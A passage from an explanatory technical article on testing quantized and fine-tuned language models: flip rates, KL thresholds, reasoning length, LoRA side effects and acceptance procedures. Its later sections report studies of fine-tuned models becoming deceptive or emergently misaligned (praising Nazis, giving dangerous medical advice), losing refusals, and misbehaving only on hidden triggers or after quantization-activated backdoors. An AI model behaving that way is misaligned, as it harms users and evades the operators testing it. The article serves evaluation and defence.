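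Flips are more common on harder tasks. In the same experiments, one 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of items on MMLU but 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies flipped 12 to 30 percent of items on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the MMLU figures by 43 percent.

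Dutta and colleagues also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Copies with many flips on multiple-choice questions wrote significantly worse answers than the originals, though this might not matter to a user who asks only multiple-choice questions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and flip rates will differ for newer ones, but the mechanism isn't specific to the models tested.

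### Does agreement fall before accuracy does?

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, argue that it does. They converted four models of 3 to 8 billion weights into llama.cpp formats and recorded correctness agreement, the share of items that the original and the copy both get right. If the two accuracies are $A_0$ and $A_q$ and the agreement is $C$, the flip rate is

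$$F = A_0 + A_q - 2C$$

If two models are each 60 percent accurate, their agreement, meaning the share of questions both answer correctly, can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and their flip rate anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. The measurements are less convincing than this arithmetic. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on ARC, a science test, with the flip rate calculated from the other two columns.

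| Version | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | | |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 62.8 | 57.3 | 22.3 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 62.0 | 57.3 | 21.5 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 60.4 | 55.2 | 24.1 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 54.2 | 50.2 | 27.9 |

Agreement with the original holds steady down to 4 bits, as accuracy does, and then both fall. Nearly all the flips are already present at 8 bits, where quantization normally has the least effect. Another of the four models, Vicuna 7B, had its score rise from 59.4 to 69.9 percent between the original and the 8-bit copy. Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to have caused either the flips or the increase. A difference in the test, such as the software or prompt format used for the originals, would explain both.

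Rababah and colleagues report a flip rate of 31.8 percent for the pair with the highest agreement, but that figure is 100 minus the agreement percentage and includes items that both models got wrong. The flip-rate formula gives 15.4 percent. To measure the effect of quantization, an operator should run the original and the copy in the same engine, with the same prompts and scoring.

Better evidence that outputs move before accuracy does comes from Helcig and colleagues. Their measure is the overlap between two output distributions,

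$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

averaged over positions. They call it the expected acceptance rate. An overlap of 0.99 means that with suitably coordinated random draws, the two models would choose the same token 99 percent of the time. The table gives their measurements of publicly released copies made with two strong methods, QTIP and YAQA. "Score kept" is the average score on seven benchmark measures relative to the 16-bit original.

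| Model | Method | Bits | KL (nats) | Overlap | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 4 | 0.0172 | 0.952 | 97.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QTIP | 3 | 0.0510 | 0.917 | 96.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | QTIP | 4 | 0.0244 | 0.954 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | YAQA | 4 | 0.0150 | 0.962 | 99.5% |

The 70-billion-weight model kept nearly all of its score at 4 bits, while its output distributions moved by almost 5 percent on average. With their own method, Helcig and colleagues kept 99 percent of the score at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, depending on the model, but needed 5.0 to 6.6 bits for an overlap of about 0.99. The choice of grid matters more for the stricter overlap target. Llama 3.1 8B reached an overlap of 0.99 at 5.5 bits with asymmetric grids, but only at 7.0 bits with symmetric ones.

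A copy with an overlap of 0.99 can still write different text from the original. Helcig and colleagues had the original Qwen3-8B answer 15 varied prompts with greedy decoding, then fed those answers to a copy with that overlap. The copy preferred a different token at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9 percent. Every answer contained at least one such position, so all 15 would have departed from the original's if the copy had generated them itself with greedy decoding. Helcig and colleagues describe all the differences as stylistic and conclude that errors do not build up over an answer. However, the test cannot show whether errors build up, because it used teacher forcing, in which the copy predicts each token from the original's preceding text instead of its own.

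### Setting a KL threshold

Helcig and colleagues report that all six models they tested kept their baseline accuracy as long as the KL divergence from the original stayed below 0.01 nats per token. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the models' weights and tested reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval from long texts. Above 0.01, accuracy tended to fall first in mathematics and code.

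The figure applies narrowly because it comes from noise that only imitates quantization. Its KL is also summed over only the original's ten most probable tokens at each position, so it differs slightly from a KL over the whole vocabulary. The safe limit varies between models too. In the table above, the 70-billion-weight model lost almost nothing at 0.0244, while the smaller one lost 2 percent at 0.0172.

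Their remedy is to derive a threshold for each model from a single measurement. For small divergences, the share of the score that a copy keeps falls roughly in a straight line,

$$\text{score kept} \approx 1 - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

and at zero divergence it must be 1. One copy that has lost a measurable amount is enough to fix the slope $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \text{score kept}}{\mathrm{KL}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\max} = \frac{1-\text{target}}{\alpha}$$

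The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B gives $\alpha = 0.0206/0.0172 \approx 1.20$. To keep 99 percent of the score, a copy of this model should have a KL below $0.01/1.20$, or about 0.0083.

The result depends heavily on which copy is measured. The 3-bit copy of the same model gives a slope of 0.78 and a looser threshold of 0.0128, because the relationship is no longer linear that far from the original. Helcig and colleagues therefore advise against using 3-bit copies as reference points, and report that 4-bit and 6-bit copies agree.

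A copy whose benchmark scores have dropped too little is also a poor reference for setting the threshold. For the 70-billion-weight model, the QTIP copy gives a threshold of 0.244 and the YAQA copy gives 0.030. This eightfold difference arises mostly because the calculation divides by score losses of only 0.1 and 0.5 percent. An unquantized model's scores vary by more than that, roughly 1 percent, from run to run under random sampling. The reference copy should therefore have lost clearly more than 1 percent, and the benchmarks should be run with several random seeds.

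A threshold of this kind limits how far a copy may diverge from the original. It does not help choose between copies that pass, because Nikolić and colleagues found that KL hardly predicts which of several close copies will score higher. Benchmark scores cannot settle the choice either. In Helcig and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, a 5.70-bit copy kept 99.3 percent of the original's score, while a 4.72-bit copy kept 100.3 percent despite being further from the original.

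### A KL scale in different units

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger KL divergences between original and quantized models. Across 50 popular models, the median was 0.44 bits per byte after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit. Judged against a limit of 0.01, these copies appear badly damaged.

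Converting the figures to the same units makes the gap between them larger. One nat is 1.44 bits, and a token of English text is about four bytes long, so 0.01 nats per token is roughly 0.0036 bits per byte.

What differs is the quantity itself. Kishino and colleagues don't compare distributions token by token. They take 10,000 passages of about 972 bytes each and record the log-probability that each model gives to a whole passage. If $d_s$ is the difference between the two models on passage $s$, and $\bar d$ is its average over all $N$ passages, their estimate is in essence

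$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}(d_s-\bar d)^2$$

which they then divide by the length of a passage. This is half the variance of the differences. A copy that made every passage less probable by the same factor would get a value of zero, and one that harmed a few kinds of passage badly would get a high one. A value of 0.44 bits per byte means that $d_s$ has a standard deviation of about 24 nats. A token-level KL of 0.01, by contrast, adds up to about 2.4 nats over a passage of that length. No constant converts one measure into the other.

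The 8-bit and 4-bit medians are almost the same, which is another reason not to use them as limits. Kishino and colleagues quantized with bitsandbytes. In Dutta and colleagues' tests with the same library, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B changed 12.8 percent of the correct answers on MMLU, and the 8-bit version changed 4.7 percent. A measure that barely separates the two versions is not precise enough for accepting or rejecting either.

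Numbers within the study can still be compared. The median was 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.95 for random pairs of models from the same family, and 2.2 for pairs drawn from all the models. Kishino and colleagues also checked whether 8-bit quantization shifts related models in the same way, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models gain and lose on the same passages in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models, 0.91 among seven Llama 3 models and 0.96 among nine Mistral models, compared with 0.67 for models picked at random from all families.

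They conclude that quantization is a structured disturbance, unlike random noise. This can be true alongside Felicio's finding that compression moves the gap between leading tokens much as noise does, although the two seem to conflict. Noise in the weights could itself lower the probability of some kinds of passage more than others, and related models would probably be affected on the same kinds. An operator who has tested one model in a family therefore has a good idea of which texts to check first in the next. Related models show a similar pattern of changes over ordinary text, but the same answers won't necessarily flip.

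### Longer reasoning

Quantization can lengthen the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Lotfi and colleagues tested five reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks and the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

| Model | 16-bit | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5%, 11.2 | 37.8%, 15.0 | 29.0%, 28.0 |
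| Qwen 7B | 63.5%, 9.0 | 56.0%, 11.0 | 57.3%, 11.0 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3%, 9.6 | 49.7%, 12.7 | 46.8%, 10.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7%, 8.5 | 65.5%, 8.3 | 66.7%, 9.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0%, 9.9 | 72.6%, 10.3 | 72.9%, 10.5 |

Only the smallest model's outputs became much longer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its 3-bit AWQ copy wrote 23,400 tokens per problem instead of 5,200, and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent. The two largest models lost 4 to 6 points of average accuracy with little or no increase in length. Llama 8B under AWQ lost 14.5 points while its reasoning grew by only 5 percent, so a normal length doesn't prove that a copy is sound. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, even the smallest model stayed close to the original in both accuracy and length.

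In many of the failures, the model found the correct answer and then abandoned it. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the smallest model's errors on MATH-500, after tuning the prompt until its labels matched human labels more than 95 percent of the time. The original model made 72 errors, 19 of them of this kind. The AWQ copy made 265 errors, of which 139 were of this kind.

The copy and the original differed most at tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and hardly differed at mathematical symbols. This fits the near-tie account, since the choice between stopping and checking again is often close. Lowering the logits of 50 such words cut the abandoned answers from 139 to 58 and, averaged over several quantized versions of this model, shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent. It also shortened the reasoning of unquantized models,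 so the tendency to reason longer than needed existed before quantization. The fix changes the output distribution a second time, so an operator who adopts it has to validate the model again.

At around 4 bits, quantization still lengthens reasoning by a small but measurable amount. Helcig and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B three times on each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. A uniform 4-bit copy reasoned for 2.9 percent longer than the original and a 4.72-bit copy for 2.2 percent longer, both far beyond chance in a paired comparison. A 5.70-bit copy showed no change. The two copies that reasoned for longer were also slightly more accurate (94.6 and 94.7 percent, against 94.1 for the original), so a test of accuracy alone would have passed both and missed the longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of running them.

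### Bias and alignment

Findings on bias and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by refusing dangerous requests) are mixed. Rababah and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of knowledge, alignment and efficiency by Jin and colleagues, which found that 4-bit models can maintain their performance. Lotfi and colleagues, however, cite work on compressed models, including a 2026 study of social bias after quantization by Hua, Lotfi and Chen, as evidence that average performance can hold up while performance on harder examples drops disproportionately. Hua, Lotfi and Chen attribute the changes in bias to uncertainty, which fits the near-tie account.

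The two findings are compatible because a bias score is an average, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a test has 500 questions about each of two groups of people, and the original gives stereotyped answers to 50 questions about each group. If the copy gives 80 stereotyped answers about one group and 20 about the other, the total is still 100. The operator therefore has to compare answers question by question and group by group, as with flips.

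Testers also need to compare refusals request by request, because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall rate. If the quantized copy refuses 20 harmless requests that the original answered, and answers 20 harmful ones that the original refused, the refusal rate stays the same. Testers need to run these tests on the quantized copy as well as the full-precision original, because an attacker can prepare weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

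### An acceptance procedure

To isolate the effect of quantization, the operator should run the original and the copy in otherwise identical configurations and compare every difference with the original's run-to-run variation. The test texts should exclude the sample text that the quantizer used, because the copy may be unusually close to the original on that text.

The operator measures token-level KL first because it takes little compute and needs no answer key. The original model generates answers to the validation prompts. The operator then computes the KL between the original and the quantized copy at every position in those answers, using the same method as for the baseline, and compares the average with a threshold derived for this model.

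A low average KL can hide rare, large errors. If one position in a thousand has a KL of 5 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.005 and the copy passes. Yet a KL of 5 nats results when the probability of a practically certain token falls to 0.7 percent. The operator should therefore also check the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, which takes a lot of text, since only ten of 10,000 positions lie above the 99.9th. The operator should also read the text at the worst positions, because a changed synonym is harmless, but a changed digit, dosage or "not" may be enough reason to reject the copy.

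The operator next counts flips on every validation item that has a known answer, separating losses from gains, and also notes changes from one wrong answer to another. The operator then uses McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues have adapted to detecting degraded language models, to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would allow. In the earlier example, 30 losses against 21 gains give a p-value of about 0.26, so there is no good evidence that the copy is less accurate. But 51 results still changed, and whether that is tolerable depends on the use. The changes may be acceptable in a chatbot but may not be in a system that has to treat the same case the same way before and after an upgrade.

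Neither test shows how the copy behaves when it continues from its own output. To test that, both models generate answers to open-ended prompts at the temperature planned for deployment, and people or a judging model compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Testers should also compare the length of the answers, prompt by prompt, and the share that hit the token limit or never reach a conclusion. Tests of bias and refusal should use generated answers too.

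Testers should break down all of these results by language. If 2 percent of the test text is in a language where the copy has a KL of 0.2, that language adds only 0.004 to the overall average, even though its speakers get a much altered model. The sample text used for quantization may contain little of that language, and the benchmarks in the studies above are largely in English.

If the key-value cache is quantized, the operator should test long contexts separately. Retrieval from long texts was the most robust of the five kinds of task in the noise experiment by Helcig and colleagues, but that experiment disturbed only the weights. The test should place the relevant facts early in a long document and ensure that the copy reads them from the quantized cache while it generates, because a single pass over the full text may use keys and values that the software has not yet rounded.

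If the copy passes, the operator records its weight files, recipe and sample text, and repeats the baseline measurements on it. The quantized copy then becomes the reference model, so later checks should compare the endpoint with it instead of the 16-bit original.

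## Testing what fine-tuning changed beyond its target

A quantized model should give the same answers as the original, so any difference is a defect. Fine-tuning is meant to change answers on the target task, so differences there are a success. Operators also need to know whether answers outside that task have changed, because training on one kind of prompt changes the model's output probabilities on other kinds.

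### Why one training example affects other prompts

Fine-tuning consists of many small gradient steps. Each step shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that makes the desired next token more probable after a training prompt. The model uses the same weights for other prompts, so its next-token probabilities for those prompts shift too.

In the last layer, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that reaches this layer for a given prompt, and $W$ the layer's weights, so that the logits are $Wh$. For the training prompt $u$, let $g$ be the list of token probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the desired token. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, h_u^{\top}$, so the logits of any other prompt $o$ change by

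$$\Delta z_o = -\eta\,(h_u \cdot h_o)\,g$$

Suppose the model assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066 on the training prompt, as in the earlier example, and the desired token is B. Then $g$ is (0.490, −0.556, 0.066). On another prompt, the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\eta\,(h_u \cdot h_o)$ is 0.05. The logits on this second prompt change by about (−0.025, 0.028, −0.003), and the probability of B rises from 0.300 to 0.310. The calculation doesn't use the right answer to the second prompt, so B becomes more probable whether it is right or wrong.

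Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the formula for a whole network. For a small step,

$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o, x_u)\,G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the list called $g$ above. $K$ replaces the product $h_u \cdot h_o$ and measures how much the logits of the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in logprobs. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the digits look alike. This effect accumulates over many steps. They suggest that the same mechanism may explain why a fine-tuned language model sometimes answers one question with facts or phrases from the training answer to another.

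Chauvin and colleagues detected single steps of full fine-tuning from the logprobs the model returned after a prompt unrelated to the fine-tuning, the letter "x".

### What a KL penalty limits

Developers who train a model on rewards or human preferences usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. With $p$ the starting model, $q$ the new one and $r$ the reward, they maximize

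$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

For a single prompt, the best $q$ gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives answer X a probability of 0.9 and answer Y 0.1, and only Y earns a reward of 1. The probability of Y rises to 0.23 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.94 with $\beta = 0.2$. An answer that started at one in a million and earned the same reward would reach only about one in 100,000 with $\beta = 0.2$. The KL here has its arguments in the opposite order from the one used to compare copies, so it heavily penalizes raising the probability of outputs that the starting model almost never produced.

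Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and builds the penalty into its loss. Ren and Sutherland show that each update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta m)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $m$ is the amount, in nats, by which the new model separates the two answers better than the starting model does. With $\beta = 1$, this factor falls from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to 0.007 at $m = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only from 0.05 to 0.038, so training continues to push the model away from its starting point.

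The software computes the penalty on the training prompts, so the penalty limits the shift on other prompts only indirectly, through the shared weights. On the training prompts themselves, when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most probable. Ren and Sutherland found that every response they tracked, including the preferred one, became less probable during DPO.

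### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix. LoRA instead keeps the original matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank $r$ is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. This makes LoRA easy to train and store, but every input still passes through the added product $BA$, whose effect depends more on its magnitude than on its number of parameters.

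*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared how the two methods change a model's weight matrices. A weight matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength (its singular value). Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the original matrix's strong directions, while LoRA added new strong directions that resembled none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. When they weakened these directions after training, the model recovered much of its ability to predict ordinary text and lost little on the target task, so the intruder dimensions were a cause of the forgetting.

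LoRA tends to disturb a model less than full fine-tuning does. Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the target task. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA also shifted token distributions less. With a poor choice of learning rate and $\alpha$, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning while scoring nearly the same on the target task, so the target score does not reveal the extra forgetting.

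Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, estimate when intruders appear. They multiply a trained LoRA update by a strength $s$, where $s = 1$ is normal use, and predict for each layer the critical strength

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the LoRA scaling factor, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the strength of the strongest direction in the update, and $\bar\theta$ comes from the singular values of the original matrix. A layer with $s^*$ below 1 should contain an intruder in normal use. Across 18 LoRA updates, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82 percent of layers. Giving every layer the median measured threshold of its own update did about as well (83 percent), but that requires measuring the thresholds first and cannot show which layers are at risk.

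The safety margin varied widely between models. At rank 256 and normal strength, 91 percent of Mistral 7B's layers contained intruders, while none of OLMo 2's did. Perplexity on Wikipedia text began to climb at a median of 1.4 times the typical threshold. For one Llama update with a typical threshold of 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at quadruple. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none reaches the threshold. An operator can run this check on the weights alone, but it concerns forgetting and was not a test of safety.

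### Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change whether a model refuses a request. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites several early studies of this, including *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023). Together these studies showed that models could stop refusing harmful requests after training on small amounts of data, even harmless data, and even with LoRA. Refusals are fragile partly because they depend on very few tokens. According to work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites, the first token of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses, so a modest shift in the probabilities for that token can change the whole reply.

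In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not do this. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, did not do it on the standard questions either.

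The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on the eight best-known questions, which Betley and colleagues selected after seeing results, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using LoRA at rank 32 and two random seeds for the open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had a separate model score each version's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a scale from 0 to 10. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the insecure answers. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B,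 became misaligned with both seeds. Three others became misaligned with one seed, so retraining on identical data can produce a model with different safety properties.

In most of these runs, the misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of its task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93 percent of the task. OpenAI's service does not offer intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

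Early stopping worked less well when the training data was closer to the behaviour under test. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on the alignment questions, and no copy that had learned at least 90 percent of the task was free of the problem. Early stopping can also leave a hidden tendency, as with Qwen3-235B, whose early-stopped copy behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

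### Separating lost ability from changed values

Fine-tuning can change a model as the operator intended, but it can also make the model lose abilities or change its refusals or values. These changes are easy to confuse. A model that gives a false medical answer may have learned to deceive or may have forgotten the fact. A test may also rate a model as harmless because its writing has become too incoherent to do harm.

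Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with LoRA and compared each result with its starting model on about 3,200 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. To exclude the intended change, they dropped test items from the same subject area as the training data. They separately tested ability on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following, and recorded how many answers were coherent and how many were refusals. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

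Their measure of change for each behaviour is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rates of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 60 to 77 percent gives 0.425, because it uses up that share of the possible increase. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models, with the last three columns in percentage points.

| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Ability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
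|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Ministral misbehaved most but also lost the most ability, so part of its score may reflect errors instead of changed values. Qwen3 8B lost no measured ability, but over a quarter more of its answers were incoherent, and the misbehaviour score excludes incoherent answers. Gemma 4 looks nearly unchanged on average, but its deception score rose sharply. Refusal rates moved by only a few points and in both directions, so tracking them would have been a poor way to detect the other changes. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 27B may reflect LoRA more than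 the model, because LoRA left the part that mixes information between tokens unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

A single misalignment rate misses much of this. Domingues and colleagues also asked every fine-tuned model the eight standard questions and compared pairs of models with identical misalignment rates. In 68 percent of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. Across the eight models, the average misalignment rate on the standard questions after training on insecure code was zero, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

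That result may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and that insecure code had consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size among models of 4 to 70 billion weights, some of which showed large effects. They used many datasets that were more directly harmful than insecure code, and prompts that targeted each behaviour, so they could find changes that neutral questions miss. It is therefore not safe to fine-tune even a small model without testing it.

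Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already represent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. It also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training and test prompts, as expected if the same weights process both. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalized, the quick cure disappeared, and the models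 could be switched repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

### The PRISM bound

Running every benchmark on every version of a model is expensive. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, propose a cheaper way to decide which versions to test first. They compare the features, which are the numbers that reach the last layer, and the output head, which is the last layer itself. From these they derive an upper limit on the gap between two models in average loss, where loss is the negative logprob of the correct text:

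$$|R_0 - R_1| \le K\sqrt{(\rho_0-\rho_1)^2 + 2\rho_0\rho_1(1-\Omega)} + \gamma$$

$R_0$ and $R_1$ are the two losses, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the typical lengths of the feature lists, so the first term under the root measures a change of scale. $\Omega$ is 1 when the two sets of features point the same way, so the second term measures a change of shape. For a single token, the expression under the root is the law of cosines. The constant $K$ depends on how far apart the head's token vectors are, and $\gamma$ measures the change in the head. Standard LoRA does not change the head, so $\gamma$ is zero.

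These are some of the results for quantized copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| Copy | Ω | Scale and shape term | Head term | Bound | Measured gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.9989 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 0.9765 | 79.2 | 18.9 | 98.1 | 0.0356 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 0.9299 | 136.7 | 0 | 136.7 | 0.1422 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.7751 | 248.2 | 19.6 | 267.7 | 0.3658 |

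The bound is hundreds to many thousands of times larger than the measured gap, so an operator cannot use it as an acceptance limit. It assumes that every token is as sensitive as the worst one, and it does not account for gains and losses cancelling in an average. It does rank copies well. Across two models and five benchmarks, the rank correlation between the bound and the measured gap averaged 0.875 for quantized copies.

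For LoRA, the average was 0.831 on Llama models trained on either TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, or a test of social bias. This is weaker evidence than the similar figure suggests, because Lin and Sun ranked successive copies from the same training run, and any measure that grows steadily during training would rank those well. On a second model, the ranking failed in two of ten cases, where forgetting was too small or too stable to rank.

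Two older measures of similarity between features ranked the quantized copies equally well, and the pass that produces the features also produces the loss gap. PRISM adds a breakdown of the change and good rankings from very little text. With eight test sequences, the bound had a correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking for Llama, while the measured gap reached 0.80 and needed 128 sequences to match it. The breakdown showed that both 2-bit quantization and LoRA mostly changed the shape of the features. Lin and Sun also added the shape term to the training loss as a penalty. This reduced forgetting by 19 percent in the run with the most drift, but changed it by less than 10 percent in either direction in runs with little drift.

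A model's loss on correct answers can stay the same while its response to a harmful request changes, so neither the bound nor the gap is a safety test.

### Changes confined to rare inputs

The hardest change to find is one that appears only on unusual prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced several models with this kind of change. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's. But when they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

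Insecure code had the same effect on a larger scale. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing it with ordinary helpful conversations seemed to fix the problem on the standard questions, but not when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. With 90 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25 percent with that system prompt. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate with the system prompt was still 22 percent.

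Attempts to repair a model can hide the fault in the same way. When a model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful examples, its misalignment fell close to zero on the standard questions. With the Python format, it was 0.41 percent, compared with zero for a model never trained on the insecure code. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as its normal conduct. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a prompt used a certain format. Their inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With no system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but the inoculation prompt brought the claim back almost every time. The opposite instruction,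 never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought it back at substantial rates. Both remedies did reduce misalignment overall. The experiments are small and artificial, but developers do mix flawed data with good data in practice.

The average KL can stay low despite a change like this, as it can with a quantized copy's rare errors, and high percentiles help only if the test set contains a trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, an operator would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the model then misbehaves in only 4 percent of its answers to a trigger, the operator would need about 750,000 prompts for the same chance of seeing a bad answer.

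Guessing the triggers from the training data takes much less work. An operator can rewrite the ordinary safety questions to use the subject, format, system prompt or typical phrases of the fine-tuning examples. But someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a third party may know nothing about its training data, and no feasible number of random prompts can rule out a narrow trigger, particularly one that an attacker chose to be unguessable.

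### Quantizing a fine-tuned model

Many operators fine-tune a model and then quantize it, but the experiments above do not show how the two changes combine. Lin and Sun, for example, tested quantized copies and LoRA versions separately.

The arithmetic of rounding suggests that fine-tuning followed by quantization needs its own test. Fine-tuning often moves a weight by less than one rounding step, which was about 0.071 in the earlier group of four weights. If fine-tuning raises the first weight from 0.12 to 0.14, it still rounds to 0.143, and the change disappears. If it raises the third from 0.31 to 0.33, the stored value jumps from 0.286 to 0.357, more than three times the intended change. Over many weights these errors partly cancel, so most of what the model learned should survive, but with added noise. If fine-tuning left refusal only slightly more probable than compliance, that noise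 could make the model comply.

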